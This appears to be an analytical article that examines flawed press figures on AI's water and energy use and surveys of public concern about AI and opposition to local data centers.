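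In September 2024, The Washington Post published *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, which Verma and Tan wrote with help from Shaolei Ren, who had led the 2023 research. Ren calculated that GPT-4 used 519 milliliters of water to write a 100-word email. That is about one bottle per answer, while the earlier figure was one bottle per 30 answers. The article's methodology note referred readers to the 2023 paper, whose case study was GPT-3, an older and smaller model.

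Other outlets repeated the number within days. *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) added that such use could worsen droughts. Fortune calculated that writing one email a week with ChatGPT would use 27 liters of water in a year. An American family uses about that much at home in 35 minutes, so even the inflated figure gave individuals little reason to stop using ChatGPT for emails.

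The jump came from the electricity estimate. Ren assumed that the email took 140 Wh, 35 times what his team had assumed for an answer from GPT-3. According to Masley, Ren never explained the figure. Masley tried to reconstruct it from a podcast interview in which Ren described extrapolating from small models to GPT-4, which was rumored to have 1.8 trillion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model. One of the small models was Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion. Ren's team had estimated that it used 17 Wh to write 500 words, or 5.1 Wh for a 150-word email. GPT-4 supposedly had 26 times as many parameters, and multiplying 5.1 Wh by 26 gives 133 Wh, close to Ren's 140.

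If Ren did this, several errors compounded. According to the leak that put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, the model used only about 280 billion of them at a time, so it should have needed about 4 times as much energy as the Llama model, not 26 times. The Llama figure came from Microsoft experiments on different arrangements of chips. A later Microsoft paper warned that such estimates could be 4 to 20 times higher than real-world energy use, because commercial services save energy in ways the experiments left out. After two smaller corrections for the length of the text, Masley concludes that the bottle estimate was about 50 to 250 times too high and that the email took between 0.5 and 2.6 Wh.

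Masley is guessing at another person's method in this reconstruction, and he multiplies errors that he admits are not fully independent. But there are simpler reasons to think 140 Wh was far too high. GPT-4 ran on servers that drew about 10 kilowatts each, so an email that took 140 Wh would have occupied a whole server for 50 seconds. In practice, each server answered many people at once. The figure is also close to current estimates for an entire task delegated to a coding agent.

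Masley found the bottle claim still appearing in an explainer by the fact-checking site Snopes in January 2025 and in Newsweek in February 2026. The older version also still appears in research. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, a September 2026 paper on sustainable AI, applies the estimate of 10 to 50 answers per bottle to AI responses in general, although the estimate was for a model from 2020. It also gives AI's "water footprint" in 2027 as 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters, which is the range Li and colleagues had projected for withdrawal. They use "water footprint" to mean consumption, which they projected at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic meters, about an eleventh as much.

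### Ten times a Google search

The claim that a ChatGPT request uses ten times as much energy as a Google search began with a remark about cost. As Luccioni and colleagues recount, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times more than a standard search. The article was about the billions of dollars that AI could add to the cost of running a search engine. Later that year, the researcher Alex de Vries used the remark to estimate that a chatbot exchange uses 3 Wh, ten times the 0.3 Wh that a 2009 Google blog post gave for a search.

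None of these sources had measured a chatbot's energy use. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, whose computers ran ChatGPT. The search figure dated from 2009, and Google had since rebuilt its search engine around newer kinds of AI. Articles that reported both the 3 Wh and the ratio were giving the same evidence twice, because de Vries had calculated the 3 Wh from the ratio. More recent estimates for a short chatbot answer are around a third of a watt-hour, close to the 2009 figure for a search. This doesn't show that a chatbot answer and a search use the same amount of energy today, because the search figure is 17 years old and many searches now produce an AI summary too.

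To see how often the press repeated the claim, Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" in April 2025 and read 100 of the articles it returned. Of these, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison, and another 22 gave some other precise number for a ChatGPT request. By their count, these 75 articles mentioned no uncertainty or cited no source. Only 5 of the 100 called for caution or more transparency, and 9 repeated the claim about five cars.

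The sample shows what a curious reader would have found that month, but not how accurate AI coverage was in general, because the search phrase favored articles that put a number on ChatGPT's energy use. One of the four authors did the media analysis, and the paper doesn't report whether anyone else checked his classification of the articles.

### A dry well in Georgia and a wrong unit in Chile

In July 2025, The New York Times published "Their Water Taps Ran Dry When Meta Built Next Door". It described Beverly and Jeff Morris, a couple in Newton County, Georgia, whose well began to fail in 2018, after Meta started building a data center about 1,000 feet from their house. The BBC ran a similar story. Many people who shared these articles took them as evidence that data centers use up their neighbors' water.

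The articles themselves pointed to construction rather than the data center's use of water for cooling. As Masley notes, the trouble seems to have come from sediment that ran into the groundwater or from blasting nearby. Meta denied responsibility and cited a groundwater study it had commissioned. The taps did fail when Meta built next door, so the Times headline was literally accurate. The article also covered the county's supply problem, which is real, since the data center used about a tenth of the county's water. But someone who read only the headline would have blamed cooling for the Morrises' well. If construction was the cause, stricter rules on digging and runoff might have helped them, but a more efficient cooling system would not have.

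Hao, who had written the five-cars story, made a factual error in *Empire of AI*, her critical history of OpenAI published in May 2025. One chapter covers Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, where Google had planned a data center that could draw 169 liters of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that this was more than a thousand times what the district's roughly 88,000 residents consumed.

This is impossible. At 169 liters a second, the data center would have used 14.6 million liters a day, or 166 liters for each resident. If that were a thousand times what residents used, each of them would have been drinking, cooking and washing with less than a glass of water a day. Masley pointed out the error in November 2025. Hao traced it to a local document that gave the residents' consumption in liters instead of cubic meters, which are a thousand times larger, and she acknowledged and corrected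 the mistake. With the right unit, the data center's maximum draw would have roughly equaled the residents' use, and its average would probably have been much lower. Doubling a district's demand on the hottest days would still have been serious in a region that had suffered years of drought.

### Exaggeration or secrecy?

Masley accuses the press of spreading alarming statistics and ignoring corrections, which he attributes partly to economics. American newsrooms lost 26 percent of their jobs between 2008 and 2020, newspapers lost 47 percent, and publishers were especially likely to cut expensive specialists such as science reporters. The remaining reporters needed clicks, and a headline about a bottle of water attracts more of them than one about a rounding method. These pressures may explain some of the repetition of these statistics, but they explain the original stories less well, because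 several came from MIT Technology Review, The Washington Post and The New York Times, which still have specialist reporters.

Masley also overstates the effect of the 2019 error when he writes that the idea of AI as uniquely bad for the environment seems to flow from it. He found that three of the 20 most-cited works on AI and the environment from before ChatGPT used the number, including the top two, but academic citations don't show what the public read. Data centers' rapidly growing demand for electricity would also have attracted reporters without the five-cars comparison.

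Researchers and journalists reply that companies withhold the data needed for accurate reporting. Luccioni and colleagues make the fullest case, classifying 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025 by what their developers had disclosed. Before 2019, no developer reported a model's energy use or emissions, though 17 percent of models came with enough information for outsiders to estimate these figures. Direct reporting peaked in 2022, at 10 percent of that year's models, then fell as AI became a commercial product. By early 2025, developers disclosed nothing useful about most new models.

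They also looked at usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Of the text processed by its 20 most popular models in May 2025, 84 percent went through models with no environmental disclosure, and 2 percent through a model whose developer had reported its footprint directly. OpenRouter doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps, so these shares may not hold for AI use as a whole.

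Google's own researchers support part of this argument. Patterson and colleagues called the 2019 error "understandable given the lack of access to internal information" and urged developers to publish energy figures. Local records can be just as hard to get. Verma and Tan report that The Oregonian, a Portland newspaper, learned only after a long court battle that Google's data centers used nearly a quarter of the water available in The Dalles, a small Oregon city.

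Secrecy explains some of the errors better than others. If Google had published the energy its architecture search used, nobody would have had to estimate it, and if OpenAI had published figures for GPT-4, Ren would have had no reason to extrapolate from smaller models. But disclosure would not have stopped an editor from describing the search as "a single AI model", or prevented a mistaken unit in a Chilean document. Disclosure also did not quickly correct the record. Altman and Google both published figures of about five drops of water per prompt in mid-2025, but Newsweek still repeated the claim about a bottle of water the following February.

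Companies have also benefited from poorly supported numbers. Luccioni and colleagues traced the claim that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10 percent to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group. The firm repeated it in a 2023 report that Google commissioned. Neither report shows a calculation that scales from individual projects to global emissions, but journalists and researchers cited the range as evidence that AI would help the climate.

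Sam Altman went furthest in dismissing the concern about water. At an event in India in February 2026, he called it "totally fake" and mocked an online claim that every ChatGPT query uses 17 gallons. He was right to reject that figure, which is 200,000 times the one he had published himself. But he also spoke as if data centers no longer used evaporative cooling, though companies are still planning large ones that depend on it. Neither figure shows how much water a data center takes from a town on a hot day, because both are for a single query.

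### Why water caught on

Nobody appears to have tested why water became such a popular objection to AI, and most explanations are speculation. The best-documented reason is that the conflicts over water were real and local. Besides the case in The Dalles, Verma and Tan cite West Des Moines, Iowa, where water department records showed that data centers run by companies such as Microsoft used about 6 percent of the district's supply. Reporters could visit these towns, ask for the utility's records and interview the neighbors. The data centers' carbon emissions are harder to cover this way because they spread through the atmosphere and harm no particular town.

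Researchers also helped make AI's water use a news story by choosing a vivid image. Li and colleagues worried that water had received far less attention than carbon. They put the word "thirsty" in their title and wrote that GPT-3 needs to "drink" a bottle of water. Masley reports that hundreds of the most popular short videos and images about AI and the environment used the later version of this comparison, one bottle per email.

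Masley's own explanation is that people are offended when water, which is precious and physical, is used for a chatbot's answer that flashes on a screen and is soon forgotten. He compares this reaction to a 1999 Forbes article, which warned that a lump of coal burned somewhere in America each time someone ordered a book online. The article shows that the reaction is older than AI, but also that coal can provoke it, so his explanation doesn't account for why water became more prominent than electricity this time. He also offers what he calls "armchair speculation" that short videos reward people for discovering a hidden evil in everyday life, especially one they can easily give up. Chatbots fit that description well, but this theory doesn't explain the focus on water over energy either.

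Ren calculated both the water and the electricity used for the same email, and the water estimate depended almost entirely on the electricity estimate. The Post put the bottle of water in its headline, as did many of the outlets that repeated the story, perhaps because a bottle is easier to picture than a watt-hour.

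## How does the environment rank among the worries people and the media have about AI?

Most Americans say they are concerned about AI's effect on the environment when a pollster asks about it. Far fewer pick it from a list of AI's dangers, and fewer still bring it up themselves. Concern about catastrophe varies less with the type of question, so which worry ranks higher can depend on how people are asked.

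### AI compared with meat, flying and cryptocurrency

In September 2025, the Associated Press, the research organization NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute surveyed 3,154 American adults. AP-NORC's *Americans Express Higher Levels of Concern Over AI's Environmental Impact* (2025) reports that 72 percent were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, and 41 percent were very or extremely concerned. Fewer were very or extremely concerned about the environmental impact of cryptocurrency (29 percent), meat production (29 percent) or air travel (23 percent).

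This order doesn't match the industries' emissions. Aircraft emit several times as much carbon dioxide as all the world's data centers, and livestock farming warms the climate more than aircraft do. Respondents may have been reacting to how new AI is, how fast it is growing or how often they had read about it. Some may have used the question to express a general dislike of AI.

The poll compared AI with other industries, so it can't show how environmental harm ranks among the dangers of AI. The headline of EPIC's summary made this unclear by saying Americans were more concerned about AI's environmental impacts "than other threats". Those threats were cryptocurrency, meat and flying, but a reader could easily have taken them to be other dangers of AI, such as unemployment or rogue machines.

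The pollsters also asked whether AI would do more to help or to hurt over the next ten years. On balance, about two in five Americans expected it to hurt society, and about a third expected it to hurt the environment, nearly twice as many as expected it to help, according to AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025). The remaining half or so expected neither effect on the environment or weren't sure. At least a third of Americans must therefore be concerned about AI's environmental impact without expecting it to do the environment more harm than good.

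Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about all four industries, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points. Forty-five percent of college graduates were very or extremely concerned about AI's impact, compared with 25 percent of people who hadn't finished high school.

### Lists of AI's dangers

A better way to rank the environment is to list it with AI's other dangers, as the research company Statista did in a 2025 survey of Americans. *America's Biggest AI Concerns* (Gaudiaut, 2025) reports that 46 percent cited manipulation, 45 percent misinformation and 41 percent the loss of millions of jobs. Fewer, 27 percent, cited AI's power consumption, the environmental item. More people might have chosen an item that also mentioned water and pollution.

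Many pollsters leave the environment off their lists of AI harms. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adults in spring 2026 and had each rate ten harms drawn at random from a set of 15, none of them environmental. Respondents were most often very concerned about misleading deepfakes (63 percent), followed by a decline of human oversight in decision-making (57 percent), political propaganda (56 percent) and the erosion of privacy (54 percent). Fewer (45 percent) were very concerned about the replacement of human jobs.

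Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, describes a smaller study for the website Clearer Thinking, in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns in October 2025. Misinformation came first, then scams and authoritarian control. The write-up acknowledges that the list left out energy, water and the effects of data centers on local communities, all of which were becoming more prominent during the study. The environment therefore could not appear among the public's "top concerns", which is how headlines often present the results of such surveys.

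Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, commissioned a much larger survey from YouGov in November and December 2025. YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over which of 20 possible harms worried them personally. Anthropic (2026) reports that job loss came first, at 64 percent, followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent). A rogue AI destroying civilization came last, at 27 percent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Anthropic's chief executive has warned publicly about catastrophic risks, so the company had no obvious reason to want that worry to rank last.

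Question wording matters as much for catastrophe as it does for the environment. In YouGov's spring survey, 80 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about a decline of human oversight, but only 45 percent were as concerned about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth", including 18 percent who were very concerned. Neither question measures concern about catastrophic risk well. Someone whose job application was rejected by software has reason to worry about human oversight without fearing a catastrophe, and asking only about extinction misses people who fear that humanity could survive but permanently lose control of AI.

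### What people bring up themselves

Open-ended questions avoid the problem of choosing which worries to list. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and asked the 57 percent who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain their main reason in their own words. Of these, 27 percent said AI would erode human skills and connections, 18 percent mentioned the accuracy of information, 17 percent mentioned people's ability to control AI, and 11 percent mentioned crime and other malicious uses. None of these four leading reasons is environmental. One man in the group concerned about control wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI, which is a complaint about governments rather than a fear of rogue machines.

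YouGov tried a different method in April 2026, when an AI interviewer held text conversations with 1,184 American adults. It asked what they wanted to tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies, then followed up on their answers for up to 12 questions. YouGov sorted the conversations into 13 themes. Work and the economy came up in 29 percent of conversations, privacy in 21 percent, long-term existential risk in 20 percent, and environmental and community impact in 12 percent. Only creativity and copyright came up less often than the environment. The people who raised the environment felt strongly about it, and YouGov suggests that a "passionate, vocal minority" may have made it prominent in public debate.

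The participants chose to chat with an AI interviewer and weren't a representative sample, so people who avoid AI on environmental grounds may well have stayed away. The existential risk theme was also broad, including the use of AI in weapons and shifts in power. The comment YouGov chose to illustrate it is a prediction that AI will change society more than the Industrial Revolution did, which isn't necessarily a fear of extinction. Still, of these surveys, only the interviews show how often the same people raised each of the two worries.

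### How the question changes the order

The table sets these results side by side, with job loss for comparison.

| How people were asked | Job loss | Environmental harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| To rate each danger separately | 76% at least somewhat concerned (YouGov) | 72% at least somewhat concerned (AP-NORC) | 45% at least somewhat concerned about extinction (YouGov) |
| To choose from a list | 41% (Gaudiaut); 64% (Anthropic) | 27%, power consumption (Gaudiaut) | 27%, rogue AI (The Decoder) |
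| To talk freely | 29% (YouGov) | 12% (YouGov) | 20% (YouGov) |

Job loss ranks highest in every row, though only narrowly in the first. Environmental harm ranks far above extinction when people rate each danger separately, but below existential risk when they talk freely. The tie in the middle row means little because the two figures come from different lists.

Part of the reason is that people asked about one danger can say they are concerned without choosing it over anything else. A list reminds them of other things they care about. In an open conversation, they have to think of the danger unprompted, so that method comes closest of the three to measuring salience. General unease about AI also raises the ratings for individual dangers. Travis M. found that people who worried more about any one of the 16 concerns tended to worry more about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48,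 and that a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Some of AP-NORC's 72 percent were probably expressing this broader unease.

Question format can't explain all of the difference between 72 and 12 percent, because the surveys also differed in their samples, dates and exact wording. Pollsters could isolate the effect of format by randomly assigning people in one sample to the three kinds of question.

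Answers to a direct question are the best guide to whether voters would accept a rule on data centers' water use, but the open interviews are more useful for learning what voters already have in mind when they hear about AI.

### Who sees data centers as an environmental problem

Pew first asked Americans about data centers in January 2026, when it surveyed 8,512 adults. A quarter had heard nothing about them. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39 percent of all respondents considered data centers mostly bad for the environment and 4 percent mostly good. For home energy costs, the figures were 38 and 6 percent. But more respondents thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs (25 percent) than mostly bad (15 percent).

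Just over half of people who had heard of data centers considered them bad for the environment, including 63 percent of those who had heard a lot and 48 percent of those who had heard a little. The difference was larger for home energy costs, at 67 and 42 percent, so people who had heard a lot were slightly more likely to consider data centers bad for energy costs than for the environment. News coverage may have made people more negative, or people who already disliked data centers may have paid more attention to the news. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

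Some of what looks like environmental concern may be concern about household bills. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* describes a poll in which voters saw pairs of data center issues and picked the more worrying one. They picked utility costs 64 percent of the time and energy consumption 59 percent. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and chose the issues, but the result is consistent with Pew's finding that about as many people worry about costs as about the environment.

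Opinion differs by party and age. In Pew's survey, half of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans considered data centers mostly bad for the environment, a wider gap than AP-NORC found for AI. Liberal Democrats, at 66 percent, accounted for most of the gap, while moderate and conservative Democrats, at 38 percent, were much closer to Republicans. The share was 54 percent among adults under 30 and 26 percent among those 65 and older.

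Young adults have also become more worried about AI in general. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 55 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life in June 2026, up from 42 percent in 2023. Worry about data centers may have contributed to this rise, but so may worry about jobs, since the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent over a similar period. Pew's figures can't show which worry mattered more.

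The share of all adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT and came about three years before Pew or Gallup first polled Americans about data centers. Data centers are therefore unlikely to have caused most of the public's unease about AI, though they may have given some people a new reason for it.

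### What the news covers

Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, analyzed 6,006 articles for CARMA, a commercial media-monitoring company. The articles came from 500 leading outlets in 45 countries and territories in the first half of 2026. Environmental impact accounted for 4 percent of the objections to AI in these articles, the same as copyright and political influence. Job losses accounted for 13 percent, monopoly power for 9 percent, and military use and privacy for 8 percent each. The largest category, at 32 percent, was "ethical concerns", which is vague enough to include almost anything. Masanet's count of more than 50,000 stories that mentioned data centers and water in the same six months suggests instead that the environment dominates news about AI.

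Both results can be right. Masanet's figure covers any English-language story that mentions both subjects, including short items in local papers about a county hearing. CARMA looked at prominent outlets, where an article about AI is more likely to be about a new product, a lawsuit or a layoff. A search for AI coverage could also miss a story about a data center dispute if the reporter treats it as a matter of electricity or land use. People who live near a proposed site may therefore read about AI mainly as an environmental issue, while readers of international business news seldom do.

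CARMA's analysis can't show whether catastrophic risk gets more coverage than the environment, because its list of objections has no category for catastrophe. A separate analysis covers eight risks that articles gave as reasons to distrust AI. AI systems "operating beyond meaningful human oversight" made up 13 percent of the risks mentioned, and help with making biological, chemical or other dangerous materials made up 1 percent. But this second list has no environmental category, and its 13 percent can't be compared with the 4 percent from the first list because they are shares of different totals.

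Sanchis also reports that loss of human oversight was the leading risk in 2025 coverage and that cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in early 2026. The environment was not one of the eight risks, so these results don't rule out that environmental news displaced stories about loss of control.

### How other countries compare

The British polling company Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls strong opposition to data centers "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment" and attributes much of the difference to Democrats. TechInformed reports that 26 percent of Americans in the survey supported building more data centers, compared with about a third of people in Britain, France and Germany, 65 percent in India and 74 percent in Nigeria.

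By these figures, the United States is an extreme case among several reluctant countries. Support in Western Europe is much closer to the American level than to India's. But low support isn't the same as strong opposition, since many Europeans may have no opinion. Public First's claim could still hold for how strongly people feel.

Canada is harder to reconcile with the claim. In a survey described in GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* (2026), 68 percent of Canadians said they would oppose a large AI data center near their home, citing energy costs, environmental damage and the quality of their neighborhood. About the same share of Americans, seven in ten, told Gallup (2026) they would oppose one in their area. Mississauga, Canada's seventh-largest city, has voted to pause construction of new data centers. Australians, by contrast, are "cautious rather than hostile" toward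 AI in general, according to Minderoo's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), which draws on surveys and focus groups.

People in Asia are more willing to accept AI's environmental harm. GZERO Media reports that 77 percent of people in China believe AI's benefits outweigh that harm, as do 71 percent in India, 69 percent in Thailand and 65 percent in Indonesia. This question measures a trade-off, so someone could worry a great deal about AI's water use and still agree. The article offers several explanations for China's enthusiasm, including decades of rising living standards, a political system that makes protest difficult, and fewer data centers (449, compared with 5,427 in the United States). Exposure to data centers could affect opinion in India too, where activists have marched under the banner "We cannot drink DATA" against a $15 billion Google project in Visakhapatnam.

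Americans may also emphasize different dangers of AI than people elsewhere. According to GZERO Media (2026), the most common fears across Public First's 15 countries included job loss, loss of human control and misuse, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), a Politico article, lists AI's consumption of resources as a growing worry in the American results, along with jobs and misinformation. The two journalists chose which findings to report from one large survey, so this contrast is only a hint that resource use is a more prominent worry in the United States than elsewhere.

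### Do people think of emissions when they hear AI compared with climate change?

Americans are probably more familiar with AI's environmental footprint than with the analogy that AI is a shared global danger like climate change. Pollsters ask about the footprint, thousands of local stories cover it, and it came up in about one in eight of YouGov's open interviews. The analogy appears mostly in writing by researchers and policy specialists. None of the surveys described here asked people what they understood by the analogy.

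Indirect evidence suggests that many people who hear AI called "the next climate change" would think of its electricity use, even if the speaker meant extinction. People rarely think of AI's environmental impact unprompted, but nearly three quarters of Americans express concern once a question mentions it, and the word "climate" could have the same effect. This misunderstanding would probably be most common among young adults and liberal Democrats, who are the most likely to consider data centers bad for the environment. These groups may also find the comparison with climate change most persuasive.

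Researchers could easily test whether comparing the danger of AI to climate change makes people think of AI's environmental impact. They could randomly assign people to read a sentence comparing AI to climate change, pandemics or nuclear war, then ask them to explain it in their own words. If many more people in the climate group wrote about energy, water or emissions, the analogy would be causing confusion. The researchers would have to ask for the explanation before any question about the environment, because such a question could itself make people think of emissions.

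The same experiment could check whether comparing AI to climate change makes AI a more partisan issue. Travis M. found no relationship between people's politics and their overall concern about AI, while Democrats and Republicans have long been divided over climate change. A Republican who distrusts climate policy might take a warning about AI less seriously after hearing the comparison, even if he understood that the warning wasn't about emissions.

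## Are people who oppose data centers objecting to the buildings or to AI?

In August 2025 the energy news company Heatmap asked American voters about having a data center near their home, and 43 percent supported it while 42 percent opposed it, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. Futurism reports that opposition had reached 51 percent by February 2026. It was 71 percent in May, according to TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*. In August 2026 it was 75 percent, with more than six in ten voters strongly opposed, in a text-message survey of 2,045 registered voters described in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

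Opinion on data centers moved 33 points in a year, which is rare for a type of building, and many commentators have concluded that the buildings can't be the whole reason. They favor a proxy explanation, in which people oppose data centers mainly because they dislike or fear AI or the companies behind it. If so, many opponents may already be open to warnings about AI itself. The plain explanation is that opponents mean what they say about water, electricity bills, noise and land, in which case a developer could win many of them over with recycled water and a guarantee on power bills.

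Other pollsters also found rising opposition. Politico's *Poll* (2026) puts opposition to a data center within three miles of home at 28 percent in January and 50 percent in October. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports an increase from 49 percent in a survey that ended in March to 61 percent in June and July. The Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found a shift in the same direction between January and September, with many people still unsure.

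The level of opposition depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In March 2026, Annenberg found 49 percent opposed and Gallup found 71 percent. Gallup asked people whether they were in favor or opposed, and only 3 percent gave no opinion. Annenberg also let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and in the summer 25 percent did. A neutral option can't explain all the differences between polls, though. In May, Heatmap found 71 percent opposed, while the consulting firm Milltown Partners found only 34 percent opposed and 38 percent in support, according to Axios (2026). The most recent poll, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, found 57 percent opposed in late November. Heatmap's 75 percent is therefore at the high end, but the upward trend is well established.

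### The two explanations

Marina Bolotnikova's article for Vox is headlined "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." Brookings, a Washington research institute, quotes it and argues that citizens express their frustration with AI at the largest sites because these have become its most visible form. In The New Republic's *Data Centers Are the Enemy We’ve All Been Waiting For*, Liza Featherstone adds a reason why people would direct their anger at a building. She argues that one person can do little about unaccountable tech moguls, surveillance or the cost of living, but a proposed data center brings all of these to a town where residents know how to fight it.

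In a broader version of the proxy explanation, AI is only one of several things that people already distrust. A data center combines AI with large technology companies, huge sums of money, strangers who hold other people's data, ugly new construction and few jobs. On this view, people cite water and power bills when asked to justify a dislike they already had, so correcting the facts about water would change few minds.

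In *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real*, published in February, Yglesias (2026) thought that people who object to data centers are worried about local effects. AI executives had told him privately that they expected hostility to AI to be a major issue in the 2028 presidential election, but he was skeptical. He wrote this before most of the rise in opposition in Heatmap's polls, so he was explaining much less opposition than exists now.

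Masley made the fullest case for the plain explanation in August, after the 75 percent poll. He thinks years of news stories about water and electricity, some of them inaccurate, are enough to explain why people oppose data centers. He says commentators tend to find their own cause behind the opposition. Critics of big tech see a revolt against big tech, and people who worry about AI safety see a revolt against unsafe AI. Masley worries about AI safety himself and says he would find the AI safety explanation far more satisfying, which is one reason he distrusts it. He also admits that his own conclusion suits him, since he has spent much of the past year disputing the news stories.

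### What opponents say when asked

In April 2026 Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain in their own words why they favored or opposed a data center in their area. It sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could count in several. The table gives the share of opponents whose answers fell into each category. Most of the figures come from The Washington Times (2026), and the last row comes from Masley.

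| Reason for opposing a local data center | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Use of resources, such as water and energy | 50% |
| Quality of life, such as traffic and loss of land | 22% |
| Cost of living, including utility bills | 20% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
| Other economic effects | 14% |
| Negative views of AI in general | 14% |
| Specific concerns about AI | 13% |

Gallup didn't publish the overlap between the last two rows, so the share of opponents who mentioned AI could be anywhere from 14 percent, if everyone with a specific concern also expressed a general one, to 27 percent, if nobody gave both kinds of answer. At least 73 percent therefore explained their opposition without mentioning AI. Masley also cites a July Fox News poll that asked voters for their primary reason, and they named the immediate effects of the buildings far more often than AI.

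The plain explanation also fits Gallup's finding on who opposes data centers. Among people who worry about the quality of the environment, 78 percent were opposed, but so was a 52 percent majority of those who don't. People who say they don't worry about the environment must have other reasons for their opposition, which could include bills, traffic or AI.

The reasons people give for opposing data centers can be unreliable, because people often don't know why they hold an opinion. Someone who vaguely dislikes AI and has seen a dozen news stories about water may sincerely give water as the reason. People who attend zoning hearings also learn to talk about water, because a zoning board can act on a water shortage but can do nothing about a resident's fear of losing a job to software.

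National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from a research institute at the University of Virginia, reports that 65 percent of the more than 3,200 adults it surveyed in June opposed a local data center. Asked why in their own words, opponents most often wrote "water", "resources" and "environment". But the institute also asked people to rate how much each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced them, and close to 80 percent of opponents said that all five had played some part. Few people bring up AI unprompted, but most agree that it mattered when a list includes it, so its actual influence is probably somewhere between what the two questions suggest.

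The institute also asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. The median may mean that most of them object to a local nuisance, for which money can compensate. But someone who fears AI could also take the money without being inconsistent, because the company would otherwise build the same data center in another town.

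### Did people turn against AI at the same time?

Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in the four months between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the largest shift on any AI question in its surveys. Views of AI did not worsen over the same period, which suggests that dislike of AI did not cause the rise. The share of Americans who expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative was 42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer, a difference that is not statistically significant. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. Annenberg is a university research center with no evident stake in the outcome, and its summer survey used a nationally representative sample of 1,320 citizens.

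Favorable views of AI did drop dramatically between December and September, according to *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, Boudreau's (2026) report for the polling group Navigator Research. Over the same period, the share of Americans who named AI as a policy priority more than doubled, although only to 16 percent. Navigator's and Annenberg's results can both be right, because Navigator's comparison begins earlier and ends later, and liking AI isn't the same as expecting it to benefit the country. In Pew's polling, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023.

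Flat opinion on AI rules out one version of the proxy explanation, in which new hostility to AI spread to data centers. But someone who already distrusted AI in 2024 may have begun opposing data centers only in 2026, after learning that the building proposed outside town would run AI. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, describes this kind of change. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, quotes him as saying of opponents who don't live near a data center, "What they oppose is AI." Vila offered no survey of the campaigners' motives, however. His employer also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it is run by an AI firm, 10a Labs (Spotlight PA, 2026).

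Annenberg's survey shows that enthusiasm for using AI doesn't make people welcome a local data center, but it leaves open how much their opinion of AI contributes to their opposition. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users, yet the two groups opposed local data centers at nearly the same rate, 64 and 60 percent. Those rates are compatible with a strong link between expecting harm from AI and opposing data centers. Suppose that 80 percent of people who expect harm oppose a local data center and only 50 percent of everyone else does. Opposition would then be 66 percent among nonusers and 59 percent among heavy users. With a few hundred people in each group, the survey can't reliably distinguish that 7-point gap from the 4-point gap Annenberg found.

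An October CNBC poll is similarly ambiguous. Among supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, about 55 percent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulation, and 27 percent favored a pause. Only 29 percent would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Many evidently want the technology but not the building, as the plain explanation predicts. But only 40 percent of MAGA supporters, who are fairly friendly to AI, were opposed to a data center, compared with 63 percent of all voters and 80 percent of Democrats. Loyalty to a president who promotes both AI and data centers could explain this gap as well as the proxy explanation does.

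### The University of Virginia experiment

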